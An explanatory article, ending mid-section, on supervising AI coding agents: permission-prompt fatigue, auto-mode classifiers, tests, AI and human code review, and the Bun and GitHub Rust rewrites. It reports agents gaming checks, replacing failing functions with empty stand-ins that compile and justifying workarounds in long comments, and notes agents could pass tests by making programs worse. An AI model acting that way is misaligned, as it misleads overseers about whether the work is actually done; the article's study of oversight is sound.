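Surveys suggest that careless approval is common, even among careful engineers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then asked 107 others how they handled permission prompts. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Sensibly, 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But these habits are self-reported, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment might have described themselves just as favourably.

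*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

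One exception was encouraging for supporters of the short leash. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to take care with commands.

Approval sometimes fails because of the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user had too little information to make a good decision.

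Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks the problem goes beyond the design of the prompt. In June 2026 he told The Register that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's report on the interview, he compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually miss a real emergency. Willison noticed the same normalization of deviance in his own reviewing, and Brandwine has been giving talks about it since at least 2017.

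Amazon instead uses what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further limits depend on the task. Nobody has to approve every step, but if an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent remains responsible.

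Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, accepts the psychological argument but notes that Amazon sells services for running agents and gains if customers stop putting a person at every checkpoint. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. Those reviews are compatible with Amazon's criticism of human-in-the-loop oversight, because a senior engineer who reads a few finished changes a day is doing a different job from someone who answers a prompt every ten seconds.

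*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both named fatigue from repeated approval requests as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in its response for asking people to approve only actions that are uncertain or could do more damage.

### Reading diffs to follow the code

okTurtles could accept nearly all of this evidence and keep its method, which has engineers read diffs mainly to keep up with the code. A nurse who responds to a false alarm has learned nothing useful, whereas an engineer who reads a good change and approves it knows the code a little better. A 97% approval rate would be no embarrassment if the engineer had read all of those changes.

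In auto mode, Claude Code accepts ordinary edits to files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, partly because engineers can review those edits later. The email lookup in the payment code and the check that treated every customer as one visitor were both edits of this kind, so the classifier would never have examined them. Its 89% catch rate applies to dangerous commands, not to badly designed code.

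Developers often step in to correct bad direction, which a classifier for dangerous actions isn't meant to catch. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers don't show that people reliably catch bad designs at the prompt, and Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether they do. An engineer too tired to notice a deleted database is unlikely to notice a subtle mistake in a payment function.

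Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for all human checks. When it introduced the mode, it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its August announcement still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some customers still do manual checks. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode for work on production infrastructure and checks the agent's actions by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but turns it off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, so that he can read each comment before it is sent. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so the exceptions they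 describe are more telling.

Engineers can combine methods within a project. Ask-rules still produce prompts in auto mode, so the shop's engineer could require approval for every edit in the folder that handles payments and logins, and let the classifier screen commands everywhere else. The engineer would still see diffs where a misunderstanding would do the most harm, and there would be few enough to read.

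## Tests and other automatic checks

An engineer who reads only the payment and login diffs needs another way to find mistakes in the rest of the code, since the auto mode classifier checks only for dangerous actions. Most teams use programs that inspect or run the code and report problems. An agent can read those reports too, and often fixes its own mistakes before anyone reviews the code.

### How a failed check gets back to the agent

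| Check | Who writes it | When it runs | What the agent gets when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | The language's developers, while the team declares its own types | At every build | The file, the line and the mismatch |
| Linter | Outside developers, plus the team's own rules | Before a commit, or on every save | The line and the rule it breaks |
| Test | The engineer or the agent | After an edit, and again on the pull request | The expected result and the actual one |
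| Staged release | The team that runs the service | After the merge | Error logs, if it has access to them |

A type checker determines what kind of data each part of a program handles and rejects mismatches before the program runs. In languages such as Rust, the compiler does this. The developer of the menu app that matched payments to accounts by email could have declared user IDs and email addresses as different types and made the account lookup accept only user IDs. The agent's faulty line would then have failed to compile. The agent could still have written a second lookup that accepts an email address, so type checking makes the mistake harder to make, but not impossible.

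A linter searches code for forbidden patterns without running it. Once the shop's engineer knows about the load balancer, they could add a linter rule that bans reading a connection's network address directly, with a message that gives the right field to use.

A staged release sends the new version to a small share of users first, and the team watches for errors before releasing it more widely. It is the only one of the four checks that uses real customers, so they run into the bugs it finds.

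The agent edits and checks until everything passes, it reaches a limit on time or spending, or somebody interrupts it. The model may also end the task itself, so it makes sense for the harness to run the tests at that point and send the agent back if any fail. The agent has to be able to build the project, because otherwise it can't learn much from the tests. Microsoft's .NET team used GitHub's Copilot agent for ten months on the code underlying .NET, the company's programming platform. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper setup instructions, though better models may account for some of the improvement.

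An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes telling agents to get all the packages in the new code to compile. Some of them replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A programmer who blogs as vjeux had a similar problem when porting a Pokémon program. The agent defined a Pokémon's "move" differently in two files. Each file compiled, but they didn't work together.

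### Writing the test first

In test-first work, someone writes the test, runs it to confirm that it fails, and only then has the agent write the code. The order matters because a test that an agent writes after the code may simply check for whatever the code already does.

Before the shop's agent writes the check on visitors, the engineer writes a test with three steps:

1. Visitor A sends 20 reset requests through the load balancer, each for a different account. The function should allow all of them.
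2. Visitor A sends a 21st request. The function should refuse it.
3. Visitor B sends a first request through the same load balancer. The function should allow it.

The accounts are different, so the limit of five emails per account doesn't interfere. The engineer also adds a deny-rule so that the agent can't edit the test file.

The agent writes the same faulty function as before, which identifies visitors by the connection's address. Steps one and two pass. At step three the function refuses visitor B, and the agent gets back a line number with "expected: allowed, actual: refused". It looks at the test data and finds that the two visitors share a connection address and differ only in the field that the load balancer fills in. It switches to that field and all three steps pass, without the engineer needing to be present.

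The new function can still be wrong. For example, it might trust the address in that field no matter who sent the request. The test would pass because all its requests come through the load balancer, but an attacker who can reach the server directly could still get around the limit with made-up addresses. A fourth step, with a request that bypasses the load balancer, would catch this, but only if somebody thought to write it.

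How far to trust a pass also depends on how hard the task is for the agent. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the tests miss a share *m* of wrong attempts, and the agent keeps trying until one passes. The chance that the version that passes is wrong is

(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

| Chance that one attempt is right | Passing version is wrong if tests miss 20% of wrong attempts | Passing version is wrong if tests miss 2% |
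|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 44% | 7% |

A test suite that works well for easy jobs can therefore let through a lot of bad code on hard ones. The formula treats each attempt as independent, whereas a real agent reads the error message before trying again. This usually helps the agent fix the code, but it can also lead it to write code that works only for the example in the test.

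Engineers can estimate *m* by planting defects in the code and counting how many the tests catch. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin for modernising old programs. The plugin runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, plants defects to see whether the tests catch them, and marks the result as proven, partly proven or not proven.

### The case for relying on checks

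A test applies the same check every time it runs, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after answering 50 prompts. A test also protects later versions of the code, including those written by people who don't know about the load balancer.

Bun had already tried several ways to prevent memory bugs, such as those that occur when a program uses memory it has already given back. The alternative to a rewrite was to stay with its old language, Zig, and adopt a stricter style guide, which reviewers would have had to enforce. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes automatically. Sumner calls compiler errors "a better feedback loop than a style guide". The advantage is even greater for an agent, because it gets the error immediately instead of waiting for a colleague to read the code.

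The volume of code can also make careful review impractical. OpenAI reports that three engineers using Codex started from an empty repository and built a product of about a million lines in five months, through roughly 1,500 pull requests. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, averaging some 670 lines each, every engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to review it all, and doing so carefully would have left little time for other work. The number of merged pull requests doesn't measure the code's quality, but the project does show that a team can work this way on new software for months.

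### The Bun rewrite

Bun's test suite made its rewrite possible. Because Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs, its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig version and the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. The discussion became a written guide, and he then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the diff, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sorting out the dependencies between packages then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a to-do list, working package by package.

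In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. The work had cost about $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner read the guide, watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original. Sumner mostly supervised the process, but much more closely than someone vibe coding would. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work.

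The Rust version of Bun was merged before it was released. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it in June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked for the switch by searching the Claude Code program file on his own computer, and found a Bun version number that hadn't yet been released. Other Bun users could try the new version in a "canary" build, an early version for people willing to report problems.

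By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. Nineteen regressions is a very low number for about 780,000 lines of new code, although it includes only what people had noticed in eight weeks. The count also comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

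One of the regressions shows how a million checks can all pass on faulty code. A line in the Zig version added a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to refresh a page when its code changes, and also checked that the file was in the right place. Zig does both in every build. The agents translated the line with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks almost the same, but the compiler removes it from the builds that users get, along with the instruction to add the file. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too. Debug builds worked, but the release version broke page refreshing for some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages.

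Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had temporarily set the size of a storage block to 64, which cut the maximum number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects hit that limit.

### The GitHub rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, did most of the work, with support from a team. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents it as a rewrite nobody could have afforded before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of Toub's time, compared with his estimate of a year or two for a whole team without agents.

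Sumner replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs a lot of temporary code to join the old and new parts. Toub's team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so each piece of Rust went into use while most of the old program was still there. If a release broke something, the team had only a few changes to check.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used automated tests and human review across 128 pull requests. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can take in at once. According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub advertised the result as "retaining code quality", which is the company's own assessment of a product it sells, not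 a count of defects.

Some developers think that even a well-tested port should go slowly enough for people to follow it. Julien Danjou, who moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, writes of million-line pull requests: "That's not merging code, it's merging hope." His tool was small enough that porting it this way took only weeks. Sumner thought the realistic alternative for Bun was to skip the rewrite and keep fixing the same kinds of bugs.

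### Why ports are a favourable case

In a port, developers can answer most questions about what the new program should do by checking the old one. If nobody remembers how Bun treats some odd input, an agent can run the old Bun and look. Willison saw the TypeScript tests as central because they could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of the program has to pass.

A port can be tested very strictly by comparing its output with the original's. In February 2026, Willison quoted an account of porting part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust, which produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The developer required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, and reported no regressions. He also kept the AI on a fairly short leash, using hundreds of small prompts and deciding himself what to port and in what order, so the result can't be credited to the tests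 alone.

The shop's reset limit has no old version to compare with, so no test could have shown whether five emails an hour was right before the engineer chose it. Engineer's Codex makes the same point about new software in general, where people often find out what they want only by trying things. It also warns that even when agents port an existing program, they tend to miss its hidden behaviour.

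Old codebases can have this problem even when nobody is porting them. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that some of the rules an old system depends on exist only in people's heads or in other teams' software. An unsupervised agent may produce code that works but has the wrong design and tests that break whenever someone makes a harmless change.

### When the tests are the problem

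Agents write a lot of tests. In Microsoft's .NET project, 65.7% of the lines the agent added were test code, and the team warned that such tests may encode incorrect behaviour. If the shop's agent wrote tests for its first, faulty function, one might well check that all requests from the same connection address share a limit. That test would pass until an engineer corrected the function, and an agent then asked to get the tests passing might put the bug back.

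Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found this in coding benchmarks that reuse tests from real pull requests, because the original developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. One of Bun's tests gave the program a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if the program refused it with an error. The Rust version used less memory, read the whole file without an error, and so failed the test. Somebody has to recognise that this failure reflects an improvement, since an agent could also make the test pass by making the program worse.

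The .NET team and the shop's engineer can at least read the tests, which are usually shorter and simpler than the code. An engineer with time to read only one of the two may do better to choose the tests, because a mistake in a test can hide many mistakes in the code.

### Code that passes and still gets rejected

Project maintainers don't want some of the code that passes tests, even when it has no fault a test could detect. METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified to measure how often this happens. In this benchmark, a model writes fixes for 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests on each fix.

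METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems and decided whether they would merge each one. The AI-written pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and were not told whether a human or an AI had written each fix.

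Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so a good part of any rejection rate comes from reviewers disagreeing with each other. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 68%. A model with a 34% merge rate, half that of the human fixes, would score 50%. The merge rate was about 35 percentage points below the grader's pass rate before the correction and about 24 points below it afterward. METR concluded that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the fixes that pass the grader.

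The half of the fixes that were unfit to merge weren't all broken. The maintainers rejected some because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others only for poor quality, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. A user might never notice those quality problems, but the next person to edit the file would.

METR acknowledges that the set-up was unfair to the models in an important way, because they had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get the reviewer's comments and try again. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the models look worse. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes.

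The models are also old now. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR cautions that later ones might do better. METR found some sign that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but it mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between test scores and merge rates, since a model that had memorised the human fix should have satisfied the maintainers too.

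Microsoft's figures come from everyday work, where reviewers could ask for changes. Its .NET team merged 535 of the Copilot agent's 878 pull requests. The team puts the agent's success rate at 67.9%, presumably leaving out pull requests that were still open. The agent succeeded most often at removing and cleaning up code (84.7%) and least often at making code faster (54.5%). It also had trouble with decisions about architecture, which are hard to write tests for.

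## Reviewing the finished change

Once the tests pass, a pull request can get up to three reviews. The engineer who submits it reads it first, an AI reviewer looks for bugs, and a colleague decides whether the team wants the change. The three tend to notice different things, but a team with several agents may not have the hours that the two human reviews take.

### The submitter's own reading

okTurtles regards a pull request made with an agent as the AI's work with some human help, which is why it makes the submitter read every line. The submitter must also name the models used, partly so that the project's maintainer can suggest better ones.

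Some of the best evidence for self-review comes from a study that ended in 2006, in which 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software for ten months. Smart Bear made the review tool they used and also analysed the data. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that in about 15% of the reviews, the change's author had added notes for the reviewer, and that reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and concluded that developers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. They thought it less likely that reviewers had checked only what the notes mentioned, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code.

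The Cisco authors were reviewing decisions they had made themselves, but someone who submits an agent's code didn't make most of the decisions in it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at the authors' own company, Microsoft. One developer compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent quite a while working out the agent's code before making a change as small as a font size.

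The submitter knows what they asked for, so they are well placed to spot changes they didn't request. If they misunderstood the task, though, they are unlikely to notice, because the code will match their misunderstanding.

In open source, often nobody but the person submitting a change reviews it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. Many of these pull requests presumably belong to small projects where little depends on the result.

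### What an AI reviewer finds

An AI reviewer is usually another coding agent with different instructions. It gets the diff, the description and a copy of the project, explores for a few minutes, and lists suspected problems with the most serious first.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement so far of how well AI reviewers catch bugs. It collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them, without mentioning that there was anything to find. Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

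okTurtles treats the AI as a kind of linter and leaves higher-level problems to people, which undersells the newer models. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, AI reviewers did better than people on severe bugs and on reliability, while people did better on maintainability.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. People score 50% because the benchmark consists of 500 bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and 500 that came to light later. The combined figure counts all of the first 500 plus the 64.2% of the second 500 that Opus 5 found. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, so the true human catch rate is unknown. The 64.2% is more useful, because it means a current AI reviewer would have flagged nearly two-thirds of the known bugs that got past people.

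*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues for replacing human reviewers, because a person reads a diff, whereas an agent can consult the whole file, the tests and the project's history, and applies the same scrutiny at any hour. But across the six leading models that Yang and colleagues examined, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and identified the bug in only 56.2%. The agents mostly read and searched, and rarely ran the code. In one case every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

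Performance also fell by as much as 25.5% on another 800 bugs, from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or how the program behaves when it runs. Yang and colleagues would let AI review code alone only when the change is small and little is at stake.

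Their benchmark goes back to 2015, so people presumably wrote much of its code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers judged 55 of them wrong, mainly using stricter tests. Every model approved at least 45% of the wrong changes, however much effort the researchers told it to spend. Over all 810 reviews, the models approved 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones.

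About 17% of the Django changes that passed the original tests were wrong according to the stricter ones. If a reviewer lets through 45% of those wrong changes and rejects 9% of the good ones, the share of wrong changes among those accepted drops from 17% to about 9%. That is good value for a review that costs about nine cents on average with the largest model, but it would still be reckless to merge payment code based on that review alone.

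The true miss rate may be lower, because the task descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Some of the approvals were therefore probably reasonable. Shen and colleagues' group makes a tool that puts every change through an AI reviewer, and it had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

AI reviewers seem weakest at noticing what is missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of the instruction files that tell agents how to work on a project. Of the human comments, 24.6% were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments, and the AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting. In a separate test, three AI reviewers with access to the full project together raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Instruction files are prose, so the result may not carry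 over to code, and an AI reviewer can make a good point that no human made. Still, the low overlap suggests that an AI review is a poor replacement for a colleague's opinion on whether a change is complete.

### What the second person adds

Suppose the colleague reviewing the shop's reset limit used to work in customer support and remembers a business customer whose 300 employees have separate accounts but share one office network address. The new code would count them all as one visitor. On the Monday after a long holiday, the 21st employee to request a reset within the hour would be locked out. The code does what the engineer asked for, and the tests confirm it. An AI reviewer might warn that offices share addresses, but it would have no information about this customer unless somebody had written it down where the reviewer could look.

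A second person can also ask whether the shop should have this feature, or whether the load balancer could do the job without new code. The answers depend on what the company wants and who will maintain the result.

Reviewers report being more demanding with AI-written changes. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers who still had doubts about a pull request were more likely to withhold approval if it was AI-written. They also valued a clear statement of who owned the change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 7% of developers reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code roughly as they did others, and 57% paid more attention to whether the change was needlessly large or complex.

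Their behaviour may differ less than they think. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, was about the same. The experiment didn't count the bugs participants found, so it doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

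### Ten hours for 3,000 lines

At 300 lines an hour, a 3,000-line change takes one person ten hours to read, or 20 hours in total if the submitter and a colleague both read it properly. At that rate, reading GitHub's 800,000-line rewrite of its Copilot software would have taken one person well over a year of full-time work.

The 300 lines an hour figure is consistent with the Cisco study. AgileConnection reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded about 200 lines, and recommends an upper limit of 400. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, when concentration fades. Under those limits, the 3,000-line change needs at least eight sessions, and the team should have split it up.

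These findings concern human-written code at one company, and the people who published them had a review tool to sell. Large changes may also have fewer defects per line, for instance if much of the code is repetitive. Nobody appears to have tested the same limits on agent-written code. They could be too strict for an agent's tidy, predictable code, or too generous for code with no human author to explain it. Yang and colleagues did find that AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger changes.

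A team can easily produce more code than it can review. Five engineers who each spend two hours a day reviewing at 300 lines an hour get through 3,000 lines between them. The OpenAI engineers with the million-line product each produced more than 2,000 lines a day. Five people working at that rate would produce more than 10,000 lines a day, over three times as much as they could review, and still over one and a half times as much if the true reviewing speed is twice as high. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

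Corrections add to the reading time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. Separate commits help because the reviewer can read just the changes made since the last review, though they still have to consider whether the new lines affect the old ones.

### Shortcuts that developers take

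Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four forms of oversight. Before the work starts, developers set limits for the agent (prior control) and agree on an approach with it (joint planning). They can then watch it work (live monitoring) and check what it produced (later review). The 17 developers talked most about later review. They rarely watched the agent live, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

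Some of the developers reviewed very carefully. One read and approved every line, because coworkers would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that others used to read less.

One mistake is to check the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it. The shop's plan for limiting reset requests was sound, but the agent's first attempt to implement it was flawed.

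Another approach is to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That could work if the tests captured everything the team wants, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected plenty of code that had passed its tests.

Developers also skimmed the code. One looked only at the list of functions before submitting and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This finds clutter quickly but will miss almost any mistake inside a function.

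The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent with unfamiliar code, which is the hardest to check. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the code is right, but it is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues caught no more bugs by pooling reviews from three different models than by pooling three reviews from one model.

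Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the large volume of code, and the arithmetic supports that view. Their sample can't show how common the shortcuts are. Besides the 12 colleagues, it consists of heavy users at well-resourced companies, who were using summer 2025 models for fairly small tasks. The pressure to skim is probably greater with larger tasks.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

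*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The developers met the target in ten months. The paper's more cautious estimate attributes a gain of roughly 1.5 times to AI itself.

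| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The timing suggests that many of these silent approvals were given without a careful reading, though some may have followed one.

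The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the target and 12,500 in April 2026. At 300 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would have risen from 17 hours to 42, more than a full working week.

Reviews also took longer. After the target was in place, AI-written pull requests spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. This includes waiting time, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend longer reading. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, even as written comments became rarer across the company. Total times eventually fell, mainly because more changes bypassed substantive human review. The slowest tenth of the changes that did get a written comment took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

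Still, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo a lot of the code if much of it had been badly broken.

However, the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer's pull requests grew 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold. A team that started with 1,000 pull requests a month, including 20 reverts, would now have 1,800, including 28 reverts. Its revert rate would have fallen from 2% to 1.6%, but it would be undoing 40% more changes, each of which could have affected customers.

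Revert figures also include only the faults that somebody noticed, traced to a change and chose to fix by undoing it. If a reset limit had locked everyone out, the shop would have reverted it within the hour. The payment bug in Karpathy's menu app would probably not have appeared in the figures, because by the time a customer complained, other code would depend on the faulty lookup and the natural remedy would be a new fix rather than a revert. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't get reverted either.

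He and colleagues therefore looked at later fixes too. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to open a pull request for a bug fix in the same project within a week, but they were also more likely to open one for a new feature, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. Bug-fix pull requests per developer still grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those bugs were old and how many had come in with the new code.

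## Effects on defects and outages

In a study by He and colleagues, more than two years of records from one company were not enough to show whether AI had made its software less reliable. Evidence on close supervision is even thinner, because no published study appears to have compared defect counts between developers who supervised an agent closely and those who supervised one loosely on comparable work. Anthropic's comparison of permission modes covered harmful actions during a session, such as deleting data, rather than bugs in the finished code.

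### The nearest thing to a comparison

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records which lines the person wrote and which the agent wrote. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns that often indicate a security hole, on the code before and after each commit. Commits written entirely by people introduced 0.12 suspected holes per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.47 for "vibe-coded" commits.

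The three-to-one difference is between people who type some of the code themselves and people who don't, so it doesn't show whether keeping people involved helps. Baumann and colleagues counted a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, whether or not anyone read them. An engineer following the okTurtles method might read every diff, refuse a third of them and have the agent write all the replacements, and the session would still count as vibe coding. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, and the rate was about the same in all three groups.

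The rates may also be less comparable than they look. The average across all commits was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people alone. If that average was calculated by pooling all the lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of them, although they came from 41% of sessions. Commits in the other groups would then have to be far larger, and any data files or copied libraries in them would have made those groups' rates look better.

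### What the outage surveys asked

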